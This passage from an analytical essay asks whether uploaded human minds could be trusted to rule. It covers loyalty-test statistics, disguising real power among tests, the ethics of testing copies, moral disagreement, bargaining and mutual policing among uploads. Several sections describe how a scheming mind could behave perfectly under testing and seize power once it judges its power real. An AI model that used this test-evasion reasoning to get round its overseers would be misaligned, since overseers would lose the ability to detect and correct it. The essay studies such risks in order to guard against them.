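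Hanson's main reply to Shulman, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, is that keeping the copies' values the same may not be worth the effort, because property rights, contracts and trade could easily achieve most of the same cooperation. One difficulty is that a mind's values may be hard to separate from the rest of it. Hanson thinks Shulman pictures values as something like a small file that every copy can carry unchanged. If they are spread through the whole mind instead, a copy that learns to run a tax office may come to want different things from one that learns to run a prison, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of work. Replacing each copy before it changed much would avoid this, but Hanson points out that there may be no easy way to combine in one mind what the tax and prison copies have learned.

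Tests of loyalty would be just as useful to a tyrant, who would test for loyalty to himself, a danger Shulman recognises. Copies with identical, stable values could fill an entire army, police force and civil service, with a copy watching each citizen. They might enforce a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian government permanent.

### How many clean results would be enough?

Suppose examiners run 300 independent trials and the candidate never abuses power. If the true chance of abuse in each trial is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. A candidate who abused power more often than that would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives roughly the same bound. For the 40 or so New York tests that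 offered a lone officer a real temptation, the bound is about 7 per cent.

A 1 per cent risk of abuse per decision is far too high for a ruler who makes many decisions. Even if the risk is 1 in 10,000 per decision, the chance of at least one abuse in 10,000 decisions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A ruler who makes three important decisions a day would reach 10,000 in about nine years. The table shows how many clean trials examiners would need. Its last column assumes that the true risk is as high as the upper bound.

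| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the risk per decision | Chance of at least one abuse in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost certain |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

No human being could take part in three million trials, but copying seems to make such a test possible, though expensive. If each trial lasted an hour, 1,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed could finish them all in three hours. If each trial had to include a year in office, they would need three years.

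Tests on copies of the same person are not independent. If examiners offered 300 identical copies the same bribe in exactly the same room, all 300 should make the same choice, and the examiners would learn about only one decision. Changing the bribe or the room would add a little information, but the copies would still share the same childhood, principles and blind spots.

Statisticians treat *n* trials, any two of which have a correlation of *r*, as worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 300 trials are worth about 9.7 independent ones, and a million are worth about 10. Ten clean trials would give an upper bound of 26 per cent. The formula is meant for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to rare disasters, but it shows why adding more copies may soon stop helping.

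Examiners would learn more by varying the situations than by testing more copies. Suppose a candidate would abuse power only to save her daughter. If no scenario threatens the daughter, three million clean results are no evidence that she lacks this flaw. The examiners would have to think of the right threat, and a candidate cleverer than they are may have weaknesses they can't imagine. They might ask one of her copies to suggest tests, since it would know her better than anyone, but if she were a schemer, the copy would leave out the tests that mattered.

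A shared flaw would also make the results of a mistake more extreme. If organisers gave power to 1,000 different people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyrant, about ten would become tyrants and the other 990 might stop them. If they gave it to 1,000 copies of one person who had a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that leads to tyranny, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies became tyrants and a 1 per cent chance that they all did.

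### Hiding the real decision among the tests

Examiners could partly escape these problems if the candidate could not tell real power from a test. Suppose they prepare 1,001 situations that the candidate cannot tell apart, choose one at random to be real, and put a copy of the candidate in each. The candidate beats the examiners only if exactly one copy misbehaves and that copy is the one with real power. Since the examiners chose the real situation at random, the chance of this is at most 1 in 1,001, however clever or dishonest the candidate is. This limit holds even if the copies' choices are not independent. If the copies all think alike, they will probably all behave or all misbehave, and the examiners will find out which before they hand over any power.

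This is probably the best thing that copying offers, but it works only while the upload can't tell a test from real power. The examiners could perhaps make the first hour in office look the same, but a real country contains millions of people who do things that no examiner expected. A suspicious upload could also ask for something difficult to fake, such as long conversations with a hundred specialists in obscure subjects. A patient schemer might decide, before her scan, to behave perfectly until she had seen proof like this that her power was real. All her copies would remember the decision, so they could carry out the same plan without communicating.

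Even without proof, a schemer can estimate the chance that her power is real. If she puts it at 1 per cent, seizing power is worth the gamble only if she wants real power more than 99 times as much as she fears failing a test. If she comes to think the chance is 50 per cent, she needs to want it only slightly more than she fears failure. The doubt that kept her honest through a thousand tests would therefore fade during her first years as a real ruler, when people most needed protection from her.

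Suspicion can distort a good candidate's behaviour too. A kind woman who thinks her subjects are computer characters may start a war to see what happens, as people do in strategy games, and fail the test even though she would have treated real people well. An upload that knew it had lived mostly in simulations might make a much worse mistake and treat real people as if they were simulated too.

A pass would also apply only to the version that took the tests. A copy that had since governed for ten years or enhanced its memory would no longer be the mind the examiners had checked. They could save and retest it, but by then it might be powerful enough to refuse. And if *3. Uploading* is right that even the best uploads cannot be trusted with superhuman abilities, a perfect test would fail every candidate. The organisers might then be tempted to make the test easier.

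### What testing would do to the copies

If uploads are conscious, these tests could be terrible for the copies. To find out whether a candidate would torture a prisoner to save her daughter, examiners would have to convince a copy that somebody was about to kill her daughter. They might do this thousands of times and delete the copy after each test. If the prisoner is conscious too, a candidate who fails the test really does torture someone. Examiners could instead make the prisoner a simple program that cannot suffer, but a clever candidate may notice.

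Shulman answers part of the objection by pointing out that not everyone thinks of deletion as death. Some people believe that what matters in survival is that someone with your memories and character carries on. On that view, deleting a copy and restarting the version saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a wild party. In a survey he cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive, and slightly fewer that you would die. People who do think of deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if they knew that other copies would carry on their life's work.

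The comparison with a forgotten night is reasonable for a test that lasts an hour, but much less convincing for a copy that has spent 20 years in an imaginary country and has friends there. The comparison also does not excuse the suffering. A patient who wakes during surgery and later forgets it has still been in agony, and a copy's terror for its daughter would be real even if nobody remembered it.

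Organisers could ask for the candidate's consent before the scan. In a forum discussion of an upload that would be reset every hour, one participant called the resets mass murder, while another said they would volunteer if they could do shorter trial runs first. Hanson suggests in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. But a candidate who agrees has not yet been through the tests, so her copies may still object.

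Asking for consent also warns the candidate. Police forces deal with this by telling officers that tests happen but not when, and the organisers could do the same. A volunteer might agree to an unknown number of frightening deceptions, much as a patient in a drug trial agrees that she may get a placebo. But the examiners would be studying someone who always suspected a test. The alternative is to scan people without telling them why, but anyone willing to do that should not be choosing the world's rulers.

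Some of the harm is avoidable. Examiners could start with mild tests, stop each scene once they had learned what they needed, and store the copies instead of deleting them, so that each could have a decent life if there was ever enough computing power. They could also give each copy an advocate with the power to end a test. These measures would make testing more expensive, and examiners would lose some of the most informative tests if advocates ended the cruellest ones.

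The copies' protection would depend on their legal status. Dearnaley proposes in *3. Uploading* that an original and all her copies share one vote and one set of human rights, because our sense of fairness needs some way of counting people. That makes sense for voting but would be a poor rule for testing, because three million copies would together have the rights of one person, though each could suffer separately.

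A commenter on the same essay suggested giving experimenters full access to read and change an upload's brain, in the hope of making the upload safer than an AI. The commenter called the idea "pretty dystopian" but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. Many people would agree if the tests were sure to work, but the argument is weaker if the tests might miss the flaw that matters, because the copies would certainly suffer and the rest of us might get very little protection.

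The examiners would have absolute power over the copies. Hanson noted that someone could torture an upload without leaving any physical evidence, so a cruel examiner could torture a copy, erase its memory of the torture and continue the official tests. The organisers would have to find examiners they could trust with this power before they had any way to test whether someone would abuse it.

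## What if good people want different worlds?

Two people can both be kind, honest and hard to corrupt, and still each want to build a world the other would hate. A participant in the 2011 exchange had this problem in mind when complaining about conflicting "personal utility functions".

Imagine two doctors at the same hospital, Anna and Ben. They both give a tenth of their pay to charity and campaign for better pain relief, and they have never disagreed about a patient. But Anna is a classical utilitarian, so she thinks the best world has the most happiness after subtracting the suffering, while Ben is a negative utilitarian, so he thinks the best world has the least suffering.

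Now suppose both become uploads with the power to remake the world. Anna wants to create ten billion people who will each have 50 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. By her count, this adds 490 billion units of value, but by Ben's it adds 10 billion units of suffering, so he would rather leave the world empty. They agreed at the hospital because relieving a patient's pain is good by both standards, and neither had to decide how many people should exist.

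The philosopher R. N. Smart made a similar point in 1958. He argued that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a duty to kill everyone if he had a weapon that could do it instantly and painlessly. Many negative utilitarians reject this conclusion. Some say that trying to kill everyone would probably fail and cause terrible suffering, and others also believe that killing people against their will is wrong. Only the second reason would do much to protect people from a very powerful upload, because the upload might be sure of succeeding.

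### Where the railway lines part

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger going no further can take any of them. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes north to Richmond and the Green Line goes south to Warm Springs.

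Alexander thinks people learn what "good" means from cases where every popular moral theory gives the right answer, such as giving to charity and not robbing the poor. The theories give different answers only in situations that nobody learned from, such as deciding what to do with a whole galaxy. In his deliberately silly examples, utilitarians fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious believers spend eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

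The same thing can happen with a single word. Scandinavians rate their lives highest, Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, and Africans are the most likely to find their lives meaningful. Two people who learned the word "happy" from the same examples might agree about almost every pair of countries, and not realize they mean different things by it until someone asks them to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

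Alexander notices the same conflict in himself. His morality seems to require following every line at once, so he expects to feel awful wherever he ends up after West Oakland. This is a problem for anyone interviewing candidates for uploading, because a candidate may not know where her principles lead.

One of Alexander's readers suggested staying on the shared route by doing only what several moral views approve of. This is good advice for people with ordinary power. An upload could follow it for a while too, by curing diseases and ending hunger. But eventually it would have to decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Even leaving it alone would favour Ben, who would be relieved, over Anna, who would regret the happy lives that nobody had created.

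### How much damage a small difference could do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turns this worry into an argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. If Yudkowsky is right, a powerful mind with almost the right values might produce a future nearly as worthless as the one writers on AI often imagine, in which a machine turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

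Carlsmith asks why small differences in values should be a problem only with machines, since other people's values also differ from yours. If these differences become disastrous under extreme optimisation, which means pushing the world as far as possible towards one goal, a future controlled by any other person might be almost worthless by your standards. Even two classical utilitarians might want to fill the universe with slightly different kinds of pleasure, and each might think the other was wasting it. Selfish people would disagree more, since each would want the pleasure for himself.

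You might care about slightly different things after reading a book or falling in love, so by the same argument you couldn't trust your future self either, and the only safe ruler would be you as you are now.

Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He thinks plenty of people would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips, and he doubts that we should spend much time asking how much we would like each other's perfect universe. But he argues that some common assumptions about AI lead toward this conclusion. Anyone who holds them has to give one up or explain why humans would agree in the end.

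The step from small differences to disaster is the weakest. Suppose Anna and a friend each score a million possible worlds, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. Anna's favourite world will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean by her standards. It will be about 4.4 above the mean by her friend's, on average (0.9 × 4.9), so he would lose very little by letting her choose.

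But suppose the two friends agree only about familiar worlds, and their rankings of very strange ones are unrelated. If Anna's favourite world is very strange, her friend should expect it to be no better than a very strange world picked at random. Carlsmith accepts that we need a much fuller account of when and why agreement would break down like this.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives part of an explanation. People who disagree about what makes a life good still agree that health and money are worth having, because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has as much of them as they can use, the remaining choices will be about the aims themselves. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might then turn people into constantly blissful creatures with hardly any wishes. Someone who thinks a good life means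 getting what you want could find this worse than an ordinary life.

On the other side, Carlsmith mentions an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace. Computer programs that learn from photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, even though faces might seem fragile because one without a nose looks badly wrong. Another person's values are likewise more likely to be a little different all over than to have one large piece missing. This is reassuring about most people, but there are exceptions. Some of Carlsmith's friends wouldn't mind endless repetition, or a perfect life inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky had used as examples of a ruined future.

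### Why other people might be safer than that

Commenters on the essay gave several reasons to think that other humans are less dangerous than this. One commenter pointed out that if people with different values were a threat to you, every birth would be bad for you. But most of us are probably better off in a world of eight billion people than in one of 800 million, because the others invent and make things we want. That is a good argument about ordinary people, who will never be able to rearrange the galaxy, but it doesn't show that we would be safe with an upload who could.

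Another commenter imagined a world in which everybody wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves. Their values conflict, but they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone. People don't have to control the future to get what they value, as long as the future has room for it. This works for wants that take few resources to satisfy, and a civilisation that owned a galaxy might be able to satisfy most people's wants with a tiny share of what it had. It fails for someone who wants to have more than his neighbour, and for someone like Ben, who objects to suffering wherever it happens.

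A third reply relies on kindness. If part of what Anna wants is for other people to get what they want, then her ideal world will contain much of theirs, however hard she pursues it. This is probably the best reply, because it directly answers the argument about extreme optimisation. But it applies only to people who care about what others actually want. A ruler who wants to save his subjects' souls also cares about them, but he may ignore everything they say. The commenter also wasn't sure this respect would survive long reflection, and thought it would depend on picking the right person.

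If the commenter is right, organisers should look for candidates who help other people with plans the candidates themselves think are foolish. Ben would be much less dangerous if he had this quality, because nearly everyone wants to stay alive.

Somebody else suggested that people mostly use moral theories to explain what they were going to do anyway, so if a theory told an upload to do something monstrous, the upload would change the theory. The study of ethics professors fits this quite well, since they disapproved of eating meat much more often than other professors did but ate nearly as much of it. But some people do act on their theories, including the worst revolutionaries, and an enhanced upload might be more consistent than the ethics professors were.

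The least hopeful commenter said that a future based on the average person's wishes would be worth no more to them than paperclips. They cited a British lottery winner who had reportedly spent £9.7 million on parties and cocaine. Someone looked up the story and found that he had also given £4.4 million to his mother, aunt, sister and ex-wife. He was 19 when he won, and how a teenager spends sudden money is very weak evidence of the world he would choose after a thousand years of thought.

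### What philosophers disagree about

If thinking about morality made people agree, we might expect signs of agreement among philosophers. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers up to 100 questions. About 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 32 per cent favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rules, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results and includes both kinds of utilitarianism.

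They agreed more about some particular cases. Three quarters thought capital punishment was wrong, and 77 per cent would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a perfect simulated life, while 13 per cent would enter. This fits Alexander's railway picture fairly well, although 13 per cent is a large minority if one of the respondents is going to design the future.

Most of the philosophers also favoured moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. About 62 per cent favoured it and 26 per cent rejected it. Econlib (2009) reported an earlier survey of 3,226 people in which 52 per cent favoured moral realism and 31 per cent rejected it, but that group was not limited to the same kinds of philosopher.

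A plan that relies on reflection to produce agreement needs some evidence that it would, and philosophers, who have tried hardest, provide little. This doesn't prove that it can't, since they make their careers by disagreeing with one another and each has had only a few decades to reflect.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Reflection can remove some disagreements. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't help him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known.

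Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had spent longer learning from each other. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Two uploads who didn't trust each other's values might both prefer this to a fight, and neither would get a larger say than anyone else.

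Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong with a prediction about someone's wishes. The prediction may be too uncertain because the person could develop in several directions. The wishes may contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. Or they may be so far from the person's current thinking that he couldn't understand them. Yudkowsky says a machine acting on such predictions should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, and should be especially wary of wishes that nobody today could understand. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should shut itself down safely.

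With these precautions, the machine would probably build neither Anna's world nor Ben's. It might cure malaria, which both of them want, and leave the larger question open.

Yudkowsky did not expect everyone to discover the same grand theory, and he did not want a simple majority to decide. A weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. This seems fair, but it requires a way to compare how strongly different people want things.

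Another difficulty is that learning can create new wishes as well as correct mistakes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game turns out. We could teach the hunter-gatherer enough mathematics to care about the game, but it would be odd to say he had wanted to know the result all along. If we had taught him theology instead, he might have come to want something else.

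Wei Dai doubts that most people want to reflect in this way. In a 2021 forum post, Dai quoted a book by the journalist Will Storr, who argues that people mainly use morality to win status within their group. Moral philosophers are unusual because their group admires people who question their own beliefs. If other people asked a very intelligent adviser to make them more moral, they might partly be asking for fewer doubts. Part of Dai is more frightened of futures in which AI does what people want than of one in which a machine wipes out all life.

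Some of Storr's evidence is weak. He says that only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous, but many living donors give to a relative, who would almost certainly know who the donor was. The history of Mormon polygamy is better evidence. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the American government, the leader of the Mormon Church announced that God wanted its members to stop marrying several wives. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought gives this as an example of how pressure to conform can change what people sincerely believe. The same pressure may be making people's values look more alike than they are, and an upload with absolute power wouldn't be under that pressure.

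An AI safety researcher replied to Dai that philosophers compete for status like everyone else. The researcher thought that people's real values are largely genetic, differ less than the values they profess, and include some concern for others. Dai answered that this concern has often been too weak to prevent atrocities.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are also pessimistic about agreement. Most people have done little moral reflection, so their present agreement may not last as they do more. They are like two walkers who set out from the same place in directions one degree apart. After ten metres the walkers are 17 centimetres apart, but after 100 miles they are about 1.7 miles apart.

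They argue that moral realism would not guarantee a good outcome. If there is a moral truth, it may seem so alien that people who learn it don't want to act on it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of thought, they would see no good reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they would probably still buy the present. If there is no moral truth, people have nothing outside themselves to agree on. Even if they all became classical utilitarians, they would agree only if they chose the same kind of pleasure from a vast number of possibilities.

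Past moral progress is another reason for hope, but it often depended on victims who could protest. The some 200 million chickens that people now kill each day can't do that, and neither could a million paused uploads.

### A bargain between two good people

Anna and Ben may not need to agree about morality if they can make a deal. Suppose they could create a smaller population than Anna would like, and alter the people so that they hardly ever suffered. Anna would get most of the happiness she wants, and Ben would get nearly all of the relief from suffering he wants.

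Suppose each of them scores the possible results on a utility scale. Both give 0 to a war over the future, which they would hate, and 90 to the compromise. Each gives 100 to their own ideal world and 10 to the other's. If they toss a coin to decide whose ideal to build, each has an equal chance of 100 or 10, so their expected utility is 55.

The compromise is clearly best here, but some disputes have no good compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who agree that worship is the most important thing in the world but worship different gods. Suppose each thinks that a world with both religions is only slightly better than the other's ideal, and that their best compromise is worth 40 to each. Both should then prefer the coin toss, which is still worth 55. If half the universe were worth exactly half as much as all of it, they could instead take half each and both get 55 without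 gambling. People with very similar values may therefore find it harder to make a deal than people who want quite different things.

A group needs some rule for choosing between such options. The table compares two rules, adding the utilities and multiplying them. Its last two columns repeat the calculation with all of Ben's utilities made ten times larger.

| Result | Anna | Ben | Sum | Product | Sum, Ben × 10 | Product, Ben × 10 |
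|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's ideal | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Ben's ideal | 10 | 100 | 110 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10,000 |
| Compromise | 90 | 90 | 180 | 8,100 | 990 | 81,000 |
| Coin toss | 55 | 55 | 110 | 3,025 | 605 | 30,250 |
| War | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original numbers, both rules favour the compromise. When Ben's numbers are ten times as large, adding favours his ideal world by 1,010 to 990, while multiplying still favours the compromise. Yet Ben still ranks the five results in the same order and would accept the same gambles.

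### Whose numbers to use

The best argument for adding comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person has consistent preferences about gambles, so that a utility function can represent them, and that the group does too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

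If two options give everyone the same utilities, the group must value them equally, so its choice can depend only on those utilities. Each person and the group also value a 50/50 gamble at the average of the values of its two results. The only formula that satisfies both conditions multiplies each person's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results, plus at most a constant.

But the theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. If Anna's weight is 1 and Ben's is *w*, the compromise is worth 90 + 90*w* and Ben's ideal is worth 10 + 100*w*, so the compromise is better if *w* is less than 8. By the same reasoning, it is better than Anna's ideal if *w* is more than 1/8. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten has the same effect as giving him a weight of 10, which is why the answer changed. The compromise is fairly safe in this example, because one person would have to count more than eight times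 as much as the other for either ideal to be worth more.

To choose the weights, we would need to know whether Ben cares more than Anna does, and we can't learn that from their choices. A utility scale is like a temperature scale. A rise of 10 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, even though the number is bigger. We know how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but nobody knows how to convert one person's utilities to another's.

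One solution is to have everyone rate results from 0 for their worst to 100 for their best. This stops people from gaining influence by writing down larger numbers. But it treats a man who will be slightly annoyed if he loses the same as a woman who will be tortured if she loses. Harsanyi suggested imagining that you had an equal chance of becoming either person, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. This is a good way to take both sides seriously, but Anna and Ben might imagine those lives differently.

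Adding utilities also has a drawback when there is no good compromise. In the case of the two religions, each ideal totals 110 and so does the coin toss, so the sum gives no reason to toss the coin instead of handing the world to one side. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this ignores fairness, since the toss at least gives both people a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that somebody ends up with the same bad result either way.

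In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying together each person's gain compared with having no agreement, and picking the option with the largest product. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, so the options keep the same order and nobody has to decide whether Ben cares more than Anna.

Unfortunately, Nash's rule rewards threats. Suppose a man takes Anna's place who scores the options as she did but doesn't care about animals. He tells Ben that if they don't reach a deal, he will torture enough animals to make that outcome worth −1,000 to Ben. It would still be worth 0 to the man. The compromise now gives them gains of 90 and 1,090, with a product of 98,100. The man's own ideal gives gains of 100 and 1,010, with a product of 101,000, so the rule picks it. Ben gets a worse deal because he cares about animals and the man doesn't.

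Lying can help too. If Ben falsely claimed that every result except his own ideal was worse than war, Anna might give in, because 10 is better than 0. But if Anna also claimed that everything except her own ideal was worse than war, they would have nothing left to agree on. Someone in the discussion of Dai's post proposed giving each person an AI lawyer, so that good negotiators would have no advantage. Dai pointed out that the lawyers would have the same reason to lie as their clients.

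### Moral trade and private worlds

People with different moral views can sometimes both gain from a deal, even when neither persuades the other. The philosopher Toby Ord called this moral trade. EA Forum's *Moral trade* describes Greg, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Greg would like Paul to become a vegetarian, and Paul would like Greg to give to charities for the poor. If each does what the other wants, both will think the world has improved.

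Uploads with galaxies to divide might make much larger trades. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of its future was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now says 5 to 10 per cent, partly because of arguments like this.

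Such a trade depends on the majority not caring what happens far away. Ben would care, because suffering in a distant galaxy is as bad to him as suffering at home. Great wealth might make people more willing to give things up, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at 5 per cent, but they give away about $50 billion.

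The researcher who disagreed with Dai suggested that an AI could give every person a private world, as separate from the others as they wished. Nobody could put a copy of a living person in their world without that person's permission. This would prevent many quarrels, but the researcher offered it only as a minimum that a good plan should beat. Dai asked whether people would fill their worlds with low-status characters to lord it over. The researcher admitted that some might, but still thought the plan far better than extinction. Ben would probably disagree if the characters were conscious.

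Dai also guessed that a utilitarian would place this result about midway between paperclips and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If paperclips scored 1 and the best future scored 10⁴⁰, the midpoint would be 10²⁰. That is only a hundred-billion-billionth of the best score, so a utilitarian like Anna would find it almost as disappointing as paperclips.

### A parliament of moral views

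The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another way to combine moral views, called the moral parliament. He meant it for one person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. A group could use the same method, giving each view seats in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

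The voting rule can affect whether the two sides compromise. Suppose that Anna's view has 60 seats and Ben's has 40, and that each side values its own ideal world at 100 and the other's at 10. If a simple majority decides, Anna's delegates can build her ideal world and leave Ben's side with 10. If the parliament instead picks one delegate's vote at random and follows it, Anna's side has a 60 per cent chance of getting its way, so its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10, or 64. Ben's side expects 46. Both would rather have a compromise worth 90 to each, so they have good reason to agree on it before the vote. If the best compromise were worth only 40 to each, they would let the draw decide.

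A single upload with absolute power could hold this parliament in her own head. If Anna thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Ben was right, she might build the compromise even though he couldn't force her to. If she were certain he was wrong, his view would have no seats, and she would build her own ideal world with a clear conscience.

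## Is it safer to rely on limits than on one person's goodness?

Anna could only build a world that Ben hated if nobody could stop her, and in ordinary life somebody usually can. Most people live safely near neighbours who are not saints, because locks, police and courts protect them and no neighbour is much stronger than the rest. The people choosing uploads could try to make sure that nobody holds unlimited power, instead of searching for someone good enough to hold it.

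### Why Dearnaley would not trust even the best upload

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that sharing human values does not make people safe for one another. Stalin had human values, and a burglar and his victim may be in conflict precisely because they both want the same television. To be safe, a ruler must want other people to get what they want, which is much rarer. Dearnaley points out that we have a special word for this, love, and that even very good parents keep some wishes of their own. A perfectly safe ruler, whom Dearnaley considers more like an angel than a saint, would have no selfish wishes and would value staying alive only as a way to go on helping.

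Most subjects could live happily under a less than perfect ruler, one who kept a palace and promoted her cousins, as long as she left everyone else free and well fed. But Dearnaley's weaker claim, that ordinary decency depends partly on police and courts, is harder to dismiss. Even a very moral ruler beyond their reach might go wrong by managing every detail of other people's lives for their own good.

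Luxury would not make a bad ruler harmless. An upload could have a virtual palace and virtual servants for almost nothing, but Dearnaley expects it to also want admiration from its equals, real houses for its living relatives, and a world where people act as it thinks they should.

Dearnaley worries most about large gaps in ability. If you raised your IQ to 1,000 and someone with Stalin's morals raised his to 10,000, you would be helpless. (IQ scores rank people against one another, so these numbers have no exact meaning.) Dearnaley proposes a legal system run by an AI that has the character of an angel and is at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. Uploads that wanted extra abilities might also have to give up their mental privacy or let engineers make them kinder.

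This turns the original plan upside down, because people would need a safe AI before the uploads could safely enhance themselves.

Police officers can restrain criminals without being much cleverer than them, because the police outnumber criminals and share what they know. A group of uploads might restrain a bad member in the same way, as long as no member became far more capable than the others.

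### Whether uploads could police one another

This is why Wyeth wants to upload many people, and eventually perhaps everyone. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth says a world of competing emulations sounds more interesting than one run by a benevolent machine, and would be a good place to live.

Others can restrain an upload only if they know what it is doing. One critic feared that people would fill private servers with emulations and secretly do whatever they liked to them. The critic did not expect governments to protect the victims for long, because democratic governments respect their citizens partly because citizens could rise up, which a mind locked in somebody's server could not do. Dearnaley had suggested that advanced societies must treat people fairly because a few angry experts could do enormous damage. Someone replied that the owner of a troublesome upload could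 switch it off.

Wyeth accepts that this is a serious challenge. Surveillance might be easier in a society of emulations, but the possible suffering would be far greater. Our own record is poor, since we have factory farms despite laws against cruelty to animals.

Much depends on whether anyone can keep the computers secure. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that publishing the technology openly would make it safer if the computers can be secured, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. The paper tentatively favours openness. Poor security would be especially bad for mutual policing, because a thief could turn one stolen upload into an army before the others knew it was missing.

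The first uploads would also have to let others join them. Wei Dai asked why they would bother once they had power. Wyeth could not promise this, but said that Wyeth's own upload would probably bring in many members of the same online community next, and would not try to rule alone. So the plan still relies on somebody's goodness at the start. Uploads from one small community might also share the same blind spots and be slow to restrain each other.

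Even honest uploads with good information might lose to competitors who cared less. A critic of Wyeth's plan imagined one company that uses only uploads and another that builds new minds without caring how inhuman they become. The new minds can keep a million things in mind at once, where a person can manage about seven, so the second company would probably win. Wyeth compared this to gradual disempowerment, a danger that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes for AI in general. As machines replace human workers and thinkers, voting and consumer choice give people less and less control over the economy, culture and the state.

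Wyeth suggested several ways the careful company could win. Governments could ban reckless changes to minds, or careful companies could start with more resources and keep their lead. A small team of early emulations might also take decisive action to end the danger, but that would again put a few people in charge of everyone else. Bans would be hard to keep because countries would be competing. Shulman thought that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed dangerous experiments could soon overpower one that didn't, and other countries might drop their rules to keep up.

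Kindness could be a disadvantage. Suppose two groups of uploads start with equal wealth. One group's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other's by 9 per cent because it spends the difference on looking after ordinary people. After 100 years the kinder group has 40 per cent as much wealth as the other, and after 500 years it has 1 per cent as much.

*2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) makes a similar argument about the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which are very powerful AIs that look after humans. If each Mind cared only about its own power, those that devoted the fewest resources to humans would eventually outcompete the others. The Culture works because the Minds share a commitment to treating conscious beings well, and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. Mutual policing therefore needs a majority that wants to protect ordinary people,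 since ten ruthless uploads might guard against each other and still agree to starve everyone else.

Self-improvement would make the arrangement even harder to maintain. Wyeth expects emulations to fall behind other kinds of AI unless they improve themselves, and thinks it would be very hard to do this without losing their values. If governments first stopped the more dangerous AI research, uploads could study the problem at perhaps 100 times human speed before anyone had to risk self-improvement.

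### One, ten or a hundred?

In the 2011 exchange, one participant suggested building millions of AIs, each serving one person. The participant thought a hundred AIs would be safer than ten, but that a single AI would also be safer than ten.

Suppose everyone has equal strength and a surprise attack can destroy nine rivals at once. In a group of ten, whoever strikes first wins everything, and each member knows that the others know this. In a group of a hundred, 90 rivals would survive to punish the attacker, so attacking is foolish. A single ruler has nobody to fight, but nobody can restrain that ruler either.

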